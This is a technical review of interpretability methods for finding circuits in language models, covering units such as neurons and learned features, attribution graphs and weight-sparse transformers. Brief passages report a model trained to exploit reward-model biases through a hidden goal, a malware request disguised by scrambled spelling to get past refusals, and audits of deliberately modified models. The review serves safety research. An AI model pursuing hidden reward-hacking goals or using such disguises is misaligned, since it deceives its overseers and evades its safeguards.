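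Li and Subramani looked more closely at Llama-3.2-3B, where the circuits for all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head attended 7.9 times as much to the marker at the start of the text as to the prompt, and the other two attended to whichever tokens mattered for the task. The shared parts look general-purpose, though the researchers didn't work out what the MLP blocks do.

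Earlier findings of reuse are weaker evidence of a common algorithm than they seemed, because a part that every task needs will turn up in every circuit. In 2024, other researchers found that GPT-2 medium's circuits for identifying indirect objects and for a task about coloured objects share 78 per cent of their heads, and took this as a sign of a common algorithm. They may be right, but Li and Subramani found heavy overlap even between addition and science questions.

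Consistency is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a circuit can recur reliably in a model that can hardly do the task. Li and Subramani tracked reuse through training in a separate model, OLMo-2-1B. Reuse peaked within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while the model's accuracy on the tasks was around chance for most of training.

The two scoring methods agreed on the broad contrast but not on the circuits. For the same task and model, the EAP-IG and RelP circuits of heads and blocks had an average overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 for no common parts to 1 for identical circuits. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56, so at this granularity, changing the scoring method altered the circuit more than changing the task did. Removing RelP's coarse circuits did little more damage than removing random sets (necessity 0.11), so their slightly larger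 specificity gap is weak evidence in their favor.

Li and Subramani use six tasks with short answers and make no claim about tasks with long answers or several steps. Larger models might also have circuits that are both consistent and specific. Still, if heads and blocks are too coarse and neurons too fine, a unit of intermediate size might work better, and learned features are the obvious candidate.

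### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, a list of numbers from some point in the model, and rewrites it in two steps. The encoder works out how strongly each feature in its dictionary is present:

f = g(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Here f is the list of feature strengths, W_enc is a matrix of learned weights, and b_pre and b_enc are learned offsets. The function g sets negative results to zero, so most features are off. The decoder then adds up the directions of the active features, each multiplied by its strength:

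x̂ = W_dec f + b_pre

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The reconstruction x̂ is never perfect, and the remainder is the error, e = x − x̂. Training adjusts the weights to make the error small while keeping few features active. A common version minimises this sum:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

Suppose the activation is (1.3, 1.6), the offsets are zero and λ is 0.3. The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Using the first two directions at strengths 1.3 and 1.6 reconstructs the activation exactly, and the loss is 0.3 × 2.9 = 0.87. Using only the third direction, at strength 2, gives (1.2, 1.6). The squared error is 0.01 and the loss is 0.01 + 0.3 × 2 = 0.61.

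Training favors the single feature even though it leaves part of the activation unexplained. The penalty on feature strengths makes the output readable, but it has no direct connection to how the model uses the activation. Training rewards short descriptions on the assumption that using the model's own units would keep them short.

Real dictionaries are much larger. Li and Subramani used published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, which have 16,384 features for each of the model's 26 layers, and picked the versions in which about 100 features are active on a typical token.

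### Why its features are not a settled unit

The size of the dictionary affects what counts as a feature. A larger dictionary tends to split one feature into several narrower ones, so a feature for cities might become separate features for ports and capitals. Neither set of features is wrong, but circuits drawn with one will have different parts from circuits drawn with the other.

Absorption is harder to notice. A dictionary might have one feature for words that begin with S and another for the word "snake". Because "snake" always begins with S, the dictionary can use one fewer active feature by including that information in the "snake" feature and leaving the general one off. The general feature's label then wrongly implies that it activates on every word that begins with S. A researcher who ablates the general feature to remove information about initial letters will find that the model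 can still identify the first letter of "snake".

Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that sparse autoencoders don't find one canonical set of units. Larger dictionaries contained features that smaller ones had missed, which suggests that the smaller ones were incomplete. But a second autoencoder could break down the larger dictionaries' features, so those weren't basic units. For example, it split a feature for Einstein into features such as "scientist" and "Germany".

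Two training runs on the same activations can learn different features, even when the dictionaries are the same size. Song and colleagues argued in 2026 that researchers should prioritize agreement between runs. That would be a useful minimum, since a feature that appears in only one run is a poor basis for a claim about the model. But agreement doesn't show that the model uses the feature, and neither do the usual summary scores. Those scores often don't distinguish a dictionary that has captured learned computation from one that mostly reflects structure already in the text, which even a network with random weights can preserve.

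Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated the effect of the error, e, when researchers replace a model's activations at one layer with an autoencoder's reconstruction. By his estimate, the model then usually predicts text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Circuits need autoencoders at many layers, which could make its predictions even worse. Nanda replied that the conversion into computing power is hard to do reliably, and guessed that the features could be useful even with bad reconstructions.

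Circuit researchers usually avoid this damage by adding the error e back. Li and Subramani computed e on the original prompt and held it fixed, so the model's outputs didn't change until they ablated a feature. But any information in e then remains after every ablation. On their prompts, e accounted for 6 per cent of the variation in the activations at the first layer and 53 per cent at layer 22.

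With these features as units, they repeated their checks on Gemma 2 2B:

| Measure (EAP-IG) | Heads and blocks | Neurons | Learned features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse | 91 to 100%, depending on the task | 9.4% on average | 17.3% on average |
| Specificity gap, as a share of normal accuracy | −0.2% | 29.7% | 28.3% |

Learned features were about as specific as neurons and only a little more consistent, and most of the improvement came from addition. A dictionary four times as large didn't raise reuse on any of the three tasks. This is a preliminary result from one model, but it gives no sign that features combine the strengths of coarse and fine units.

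The result for indirect objects suggests why fine units recur so rarely. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared left accuracy at 100 per cent, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani concluded that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name change with the name. If they are right, a circuit defined by recurring features will leave out the ones that pick out the name, which are the part of the mechanism the researcher most wants to explain.

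### The return to neurons

If learned features are no better than neurons on these checks, the extra network needs another justification. For circuits, the usual one was that features allow much smaller explanations than neurons do. Arora and colleagues showed that much of this advantage came from how earlier studies had measured neurons.

Those studies had often examined the output of an MLP block, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations before this mixing, which made the circuits for subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. The likely reason is that the network applies its non-linear step to each neuron separately, which sets individual neurons apart from individual numbers in the block's output. Features still did slightly better until the researchers switched from integrated gradients to RelP. With RelP,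 about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, and ablating them removed nearly all of the behaviour.

They also traced how the model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, a case that other researchers had studied with learned features. Small groups of neurons corresponded to single steps, such as city to state, and steering them changed the answer. Using neurons also leaves no error term and spares researchers from training a new dictionary for every stage of a model's training.

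Li and Subramani's feature circuits seem to contradict this, because they had about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits, averaging 226 against 2,242. But the study defined "top 10 per cent" differently for the two units. For neurons it meant 10 per cent of all 239,616, or about 24,000 per example. For features it meant 10 per cent of those whose activation differed between the original and counterfactual prompts, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The definitions alone therefore made the neuron selection roughly 8 to 22 times larger. The smaller feature circuits did cause similar damage, so features may still be more compact on some tasks, but the tenfold figure is a poor estimate of the difference.

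Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, published by the AI company Goodfire in October 2026, argues that the field has misread its main evidence for superposition and that most neurons in modern models are understandable as they are.

The essay begins with Inception v1, an early image-recognition network in which one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both. He also retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of neurons in the last layer that were easy to interpret rose from almost zero to 99 to 100 per cent.

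He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. He reports that the smaller networks' neurons covered broader categories, with one neuron for all kinds of car where a larger network had several. If superposition were the explanation, the smaller networks should have packed unrelated things together, as the toy network with five features and two dimensions did.

Cammarata's estimates for language models are for neuron poles, where a pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of poles had one main function, another 7 per cent had two related functions, and he and his colleagues did not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He attributes the change to better tools and newer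 models.

Cammarata acknowledges that these figures depend on what counts as one job. They also depend on how far the researcher looks into weak activations, and he warns against treating the estimate as precise. Many apparent exceptions fit a pattern he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron extends to something related as it develops. One neuron began by detecting "iy", then extended to "diy" and later to "do it yourself". He watched this happen during training, which is better evidence than an explanation based only on the finished neuron. But "do it yourself" doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the final neuron might reasonably have counted two jobs.

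### What the neuron measurements show

The companion paper has firmer tests. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and reported three main results:

- On each token, they could set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss (its error in predicting text) rose by only 2.9 per cent.
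- Most neurons had either a single computational role or one that mattered far more than the rest.
- AI agents wrote short descriptions of neurons. From a description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. It could also simulate strong activations well enough to undo 73 per cent of the damage that could be repaired after ablating the neuron.

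The 95 per cent figure comes from the least demanding of these tests, because random text usually has nothing to do with the neuron's topic. The simulation result is more impressive because it tests how strongly a neuron fires on each token and whether that matters to the model. Both tests work best for strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. They also accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

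The small rise in loss deserves the same suspicion that Bushnaq brought to autoencoders, because a small change in loss can correspond to a large change in the compute needed to train a model. The result also comes from only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9 per cent limit to 23 open models and counted how many neurons each had to keep per token.

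| Family (ordinary MLP blocks) | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so more neurons mattered on each token. For the model that Tigges and colleagues tested, the share they kept rose from 7.8 to about 18 per cent once inneratom-ai included the neurons of an expert that is always switched on. Choosing the strongest neurons across the whole model reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

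The router may also make neurons in mixture-of-experts models look cleaner than they are, because each expert receives only some tokens and its neurons have fewer chances to respond to unrelated things. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. This is another possible explanation for Herbst and colleagues' finding that experts have cleaner neurons. inneratom-ai hasn't run this check on the Goodfire model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

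Another approach is to describe neurons by their effect on the output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of the text that activates this neuron didn't mention John, and someone reading only the inputs would see two unrelated topics.

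By this standard, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. Shone and Dunlap also found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons generally represent related concepts. This qualifies the conclusion that Nanda and colleagues drew from the sports facts, because storage spread across many neurons may still be readable even if no short algorithm describes it.

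In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that the stream needs compression far more than the neurons do. Gemma 2 2B fits her second point, since its stream has 2,304 numbers per token and each MLP block has four times as many neurons. On this view, neurons could be good units inside MLP blocks, but researchers would still need directions to describe what passes between blocks.

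### From readable neurons to complex behaviour

Some of the reaction to Cammarata's essay was about how much follows from it, and *Media Monitor* reports three criticisms. Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work. Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much.

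Even if 90 per cent of neurons have one main function, a list of those functions doesn't explain a model's behaviour. In the largest Gemma 3 model, about 286,000 neurons matter on a single token, which form some 41 billion pairs. In a model that adjusts its answers to suit the user's beliefs, labels might identify neurons for political opinions, agreement and polite phrasing. They wouldn't show whether the model is deferring to the user or imitating the prompt's style, because both could involve the same neurons in different ways. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

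The labels may also depend on the text researchers used to find them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, points out that interpretability is supposed to help with unexpected behaviour, so explanations of familiar text are a weak test. The post recommends testing on nonsense, system prompts, jailbreak attempts, strings known to cause strange behaviour, and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes the modest standard that an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does.

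The evidence that readable neurons help with safety work is mixed so far. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons chosen by their descriptions detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with these neurons worked about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in models that researchers had deliberately modified, but the unmodified model was available for comparison, which narrows the search considerably.

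### Dividing the weights instead

Neurons, directions and learned features all describe activations, so what researchers find depends on the text they run through the model. Weight decomposition, also called parameter decomposition, divides the model's weights. In a typical version, each weight matrix W is a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece reads one direction, vᵢ, from the incoming activation and writes another, uᵢ. The pieces are trained to add up to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any one input. A researcher can then test which pieces are necessary for a task and remove the rest.

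In principle, this method addresses two faults of sparse autoencoders. The pieces add up to the real network, so no large part of the network has to go into an error term, and each piece is something the network can do rather than a pattern in its activations. But the method still looks for a short description, and researchers have to choose how strongly to favour brevity.

VPD, a Goodfire method of this kind, found fewer active pieces in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, and Linsefors treats this as evidence against superposition in neurons. If every mechanism has its own piece, there are enough neurons that none has to implement several mechanisms. But a method that missed or merged some mechanisms would also find few pieces, so the count alone is only modest support.

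### Purpose, behaviour and test

An MLP block may be a good unit for finding where a model looks up a fact, but it's a bad one for removing a single ability, since ablating the blocks that matter for one task damages the others about as much. Steering requires less understanding than locating facts or removing abilities, and many units will work for it. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) groups neurons that tend to be active together and reports that these groups steered Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2 better than both sparse-autoencoder features and ordinary steering vectors made from labelled examples. That makes groups of neurons a promising unit for control, though not necessarily for explanation.

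The right unit depends on the behaviour being studied as much as on the purpose. Addition was an exception in several of Li and Subramani's tests. Across their five models, ablating the heads and blocks in addition's circuit but not in another task's removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and only 25 per cent on other tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, reuse for addition rose from 4 per cent with neurons to 41 per cent with learned features, and no other task improved nearly as much. Addition may use an unusually distinct set of parts, and a researcher who studied only arithmetic could easily conclude that features are the right unit in general.

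Researchers cannot tell beforehand whether an unfamiliar behaviour resembles addition or indirect objects. They can run the same study with two or three kinds of unit and see which conclusions hold, but this multiplies the work, and the answer still depends on the test. In tests on true-or-false logic questions, circuits of heads and blocks recurred across examples, but removing them did little more damage than removing random sets. However, four of the five models answered only 57 to 72 per cent of these questions correctly, when guessing would have given about half. They had so little ability to lose that no choice of unit could have done well, so the result does not count against heads and blocks.

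## How far do feature graphs get without a prior hypothesis?

Researchers who can't guess how a model produces a behaviour can still look for the features that affected the output. Several groups start by graphing these features and the connections between them, then use the graph to form a hypothesis and test it with edits.

### From a dictionary to a graph

Marks and colleagues developed sparse feature circuits for behaviours whose mechanisms nobody can anticipate. Probes and distributed alignment search need a concept or an algorithm to start from, but sparse autoencoders don't, so Marks and colleagues used learned features as their units. They built each graph in four steps:

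1. They rewrote the activations at every layer as a sum of features plus an error term.
2. They treated each feature and each error term as a node, and used gradients to estimate how much the score would change if they patched it.
3. They averaged these estimates over the prompts and dropped the nodes with small effects.
4. They estimated the connections between the remaining nodes in a similar way and kept the strong ones.

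The method can also work without counterfactual prompts. In that version, the researchers estimated the effect of setting each feature to zero. They needed only some text and a score, such as the log probability of the right answer.

For subject–verb agreement, about 100 nodes recovered most of the behaviour of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and about 500 recovered most of Gemma 2 2B's. Some of those nodes were error terms, which nobody can interpret, and removing the error terms in the residual stream badly disrupted both models. The researchers also left the first third of each circuit out of the test, because its features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different words.

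The hand-labelled graphs were smaller, with 86 nodes for Pythia and 223 for Gemma, and recovered only 21 per cent of the behaviour. Even so, the Gemma graph included features that a guess based on grammar might have missed. These features track whether the current noun phrase is singular or plural, and stay active until the phrase ends.

### Removing an unwanted cue

Marks and colleagues then used a graph to repair a classifier that relied on gender to predict profession. The classifier, a simple layer on top of a language model, was trained to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In its training data every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. On balanced data, the Pythia version got the profession right 61.9 per cent of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4 per cent of the time.

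The researchers computed the classifier's feature circuit, which had 67 features in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They looked at text that activated each feature and judged 55 of the Pythia features and 43 of the Gemma features irrelevant to a person's profession. They set those features to zero, then retrained the final layer on the same biased data. The table gives accuracy in per cent on balanced biographies. A classifier that ignores gender should score about 50 on gender, and "worst group" is the lowest accuracy for any combination of gender and profession.

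| Classifier | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
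| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

The repaired classifiers performed nearly as well as ones trained on balanced data, even though the researchers repaired them without balanced labels. This is good evidence that a feature graph can expose a cue without anyone first locating it. But the researchers had planted the cue themselves, and a feature for women's biographies is easy to recognize as irrelevant to nursing. Judging whether a feature for a confident tone is relevant to an honest answer would be much harder.

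They gave up on a version that used neurons because they could interpret almost none of them. Their "neurons" included numbers from block outputs, as in the other early studies that Arora and colleagues criticised, so the comparison probably makes neurons look worse than they are.

### Letting the model's own data define the behaviours

The researchers still chose the behaviour in that experiment, but Marks and colleagues also tried to automate this choice. Each example was a passage from a large collection of text, together with the next token. For each example, they computed a list of numbers, such as the gradient of the model's prediction with respect to its weights, which shows how training on that example would change the model. They then used a clustering algorithm to group examples with similar lists and computed a feature circuit for each group. This produced thousands of circuits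 in Pythia without anyone specifying a task.

One group consisted of sequences that count upwards, such as numbered steps in instructions, and another of passages where the next word is "to", as in "asked to". Each looked like a single behaviour, but the circuits suggested that each combined two mechanisms. In the counting group, some features represent succession in general, while others copy the number that followed an earlier match, such as the "3" in "A3" when "A" appears again, so that the model can predict 4. Clustering therefore doesn't guarantee one mechanism per group. Rai and colleagues later grouped prompts by attribution scores to deal with the same problem, with mixed success.

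Marks and colleagues say that evaluating the groups and their circuits is still an open problem, and they published most of the circuits without labels. The behaviours they describe are also narrow, such as predicting the commas in dates, because each example involves predicting only one token. A habit of agreeing with the user probably wouldn't form such a group, because it may take a whole reply to appear.

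### How an attribution graph works

Researchers at Anthropic applied a related idea to a commercial model. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a second network to do the work of the model's MLP blocks. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation, whereas this network, a transcoder, reads the input to an MLP block and predicts the output from a few active features. In their cross-layer version, a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

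ŷ_ℓ = W_(1→ℓ) a_1 + W_(2→ℓ) a_2 + … + W_(ℓ→ℓ) a_ℓ

Here ŷ_ℓ is the predicted MLP output at layer ℓ, a_k lists the strengths of the features that read from layer k, and W_(k→ℓ) holds the learned weights from those features to layer ℓ.

This design makes graphs shorter, because a signal that would otherwise repeat across several layers appears as a single feature. On one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 when each layer had its own transcoder. But the shorter graph can hide steps the model takes. The longer graph showed features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other over several layers, which the shorter graph left out.

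An 18-layer research model chose the same next token as before on only 50 per cent of test prompts when every MLP block was replaced. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a more exact copy for each prompt they study, adding error terms that make up the difference between the transcoder's output and the real one. They also freeze the attention patterns (which determine how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the LayerNorm scaling factors at their values from the real run. The copy then gives exactly the original output on that prompt, though possibly by a different mechanism.

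Freezing these values makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear, so each connection has a definite size:

connection from s to t = strength of s × weight from s to t

The connections into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting "Austin" receives 3.0 from a "Texas" feature (strength 2 times weight 1.5), 1.2 from a feature for naming capitals, and 0.8 from error terms. The total is 5.0, and the 16 per cent that comes from error terms is unexplained. Error terms have no inputs, so nobody can trace them further back.

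Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers prune the graph. They scale each node's incoming connections so that their absolute sizes add up to 1, put them in a matrix A, and add up the paths of every length:

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Suppose "Texas" supplies 0.1 of the output's input directly. It also supplies 0.5 of the input to another feature, which supplies 0.4 of the output's input. The total influence of "Texas" on the output is then 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3. The researchers keep the nodes and connections with the most influence. Their usual setting removes about nine tenths of the nodes and lowers the explained share of behaviour by about 20 per cent.

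### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used these graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out the state first or memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labelled the features in the graph by looking at text that activated them and at the tokens they promoted. They then grouped similar features by hand into what they call supernodes, so that several features about Texas became one "Texas" node. The simplified graph contained these paths:

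- Dallas → Texas → say Austin
- capital → say a capital → say Austin
- Dallas → Austin, directly

They concluded that the model probably works through Texas and uses a shortcut at the same time. To check this, they edited the real model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but left the "say a capital" features almost unchanged, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, it named things that weren't capitals.

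In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced the state. They drew a second graph for the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found the features for California. They then suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and switched on the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the model had relied only on the shortcut, changing the state should have made little difference. Similar swaps worked for places that aren't US states, but some needed stronger edits.

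The model's answers after an edit are better evidence than the changes in other features. During the edit, the researchers hold the edited layers at values that follow the graph, so some of the predicted changes in features are bound to appear. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to the model's output.

The Dallas example provides little evidence about whether feature graphs can reveal unanticipated mechanisms, because both explanations were obvious beforehand. A better example is a poem in which the model was given a first line ending in "grab it" and wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the end of the second line, but they gave up that hypothesis when the graph showed features for "rabbit" and "habit" already active on the line break before it. Editing those features at the line break changed the last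 word, while the same edit at other tokens had no effect. The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they tried.

### When the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples come from those successes. When a graph was readable, they usually needed one or two hours to work out the overall picture, and testing it could take longer.

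Each graph explains one token on one prompt. Graphs are hard to combine because features are often narrower than the concept a researcher has in mind. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Two graphs can therefore contain different features even when the model does much the same thing on both prompts.

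Grouping features by hand helps, but it brings back some of the guesswork. In one example, the model had to form an acronym from the name of an invented organisation. Three features responded to the word "digital" in different contexts, and the researchers grouped them after recognising that all that mattered was the word's first letter, D. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method could produce all the groups they needed.

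Labels can be wrong too. Ameisen and colleagues checked addition features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling the same features from text examples. One feature seemed to represent sums ending in 5, but it actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can check a feature about refusing requests this exhaustively.

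A graph also shows only active features, but sometimes a feature matters because it is inactive. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar names switch off features for being unable to answer. The researchers found these features by comparing a question about Michael Jordan with one about the invented "Michael Batkin". They had to suspect that familiarity mattered before writing that pair of prompts.

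On unusual prompts, error terms can make up most of the graph's nodes. When the researchers disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so they couldn't trace why the model refused. This is a serious weakness for safety work because attempts to bypass a model's safeguards often look nothing like ordinary text.

The graphs also become less reliable in layers further from an edit. One layer after the edit, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over later layers.

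### Filling in the attention

More basically, freezing the attention patterns means the graph can't explain why the model attends to particular tokens. After "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, which is the central step in induction. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph similarly leaves out the step in which the model selects 1945.

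Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this by breaking attention scores into pairs of features. Before normalisation, a head's score for looking from one position to another is a product, qᵀWk. Here q is the residual stream at the position that is looking, k is the stream at the position it might look at, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. If q is a sum of features q₁ + q₂ and k is a sum k₁ + k₂, the score becomes:

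q₁ᵀWk₁ + q₁ᵀWk₂ + q₂ᵀWk₁ + q₂ᵀWk₂

Each term is the contribution of one pair, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did. In the Sally example, the important heads attended to "Sally" because of a feature for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed that feature from the heads' input at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted typical names for aunts. They had to edit 3 to 10 per cent of the heads, apparently because other heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention, they needed fewer than half as many edits to get the same effect.

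For the multiple-choice question, the heads attended to features that mark a correct answer, and moving those features to another option changed the model's choice. This result goes further than the Chinchilla study, in which researchers had to guess what the "correct letter" heads attended to.

The method has its own limitations. Kamath and colleagues switched to sparse autoencoders on the residual stream, so the connections that pass through MLP blocks are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt being studied. They also explain the score for each position separately, although how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores of the others. A researcher still has to inspect the other positions by hand to find out why the head didn't attend to them.

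### Training models that are easier to read

Sparse feature circuits and attribution graphs both describe an already trained model in new units. OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* instead trained new models with very few connections. After each training step, all but the largest weights in every matrix were set to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron could then read from and write to only a few places, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept over many neurons.

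The models learned to predict Python code. The researchers wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. In one, the model had to close a string with a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one. In another, it had to remember whether a variable was a set or a string. For each task, they removed as many nodes as they could by mean ablation while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

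The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.

The model's circuit for closing brackets detects nested lists by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checking whether the average is high enough. Two open brackets average 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.05 over 40, so the researchers predicted that the model would treat a long nested list as flat. They found that it did, and that ordinary models of similar ability made the same error. They could also make the model treat a flat list as nested by putting stray brackets in a comment before it.

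The researchers interpreted only three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. In principle, someone could find such a circuit by following the connections, with no task in mind. The researchers think this would be possible for the quotation-mark circuit, whose main components have only 41 connections in total, including the 9 in the circuit. They doubt that anyone could trace the bracket circuit without examples of the task, because six of its channels alone have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

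Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. At a fixed total size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce models that compete with the best ordinary ones.

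They therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. When they edited the sparse model's representation of the quotation mark type and mapped the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. They suggest training such sparse copies only on important kinds of text, such as examples of deception, but someone would first have to decide which texts count as deception.

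*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of a sparse model's surviving weights are individually interpretable, far more than in an ordinary Pythia model. But one weight can belong to many circuits and do something different in each, so a description based on one kind of text may not apply to another.

### What a researcher still has to supply

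The table compares these methods by the five things that a circuit study normally has to settle first.

| Method | Prompts | Counterfactuals | Score | Unit | Guess about the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature circuits for a chosen task | Researcher collects them | Optional | Researcher chooses it | Learned features | Not needed to build the graph |
| Feature circuits with clustering | Clustering finds them | Not needed | Probability of the actual next token | Learned features | Not needed to build the graph |
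| Attribution graphs | One at a time | Needed to find relevant inactive features | One output token | Transcoder features, grouped by hand | Needed to group the features |
| Weight-sparse models | Researcher writes a task | Not needed for pruning | Choice between two tokens | Neurons and channels of a specially trained model | Not needed to find the circuit |

None of the four methods requires researchers to guess the mechanism in advance. Clustering removes more of the other requirements than the other three do, but it produces thousands of unexplained circuits. None of the four gives a score for an answer several paragraphs long.

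### From single tokens to whole replies

One way to study a long answer is to find the token where the behaviour begins. Lindsey and colleagues did this with a model trained to please reward models (the systems that score answers during training) by exploiting their known biases. In one reply, the model suddenly changed the subject to voting or calling the emergency services. The researchers drew a graph for the first word after the change and found features representing the biases. Although the graph explained only that token, they tested the features on entire replies. When they suppressed the features and sampled 50 replies, 6 per cent mentioned emergency calls and none mentioned voting. The approach worked because the change of subject was abrupt and easy to count, and because the researchers already knew about the hidden goal.

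In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations averaged over each conversation turn, rather than on activations at individual tokens. Each turn therefore has a fixed number of active features, 128 in their experiments, regardless of its length. They also drew attribution graphs with nodes for each turn instead of each token, and tested the connections with edits.

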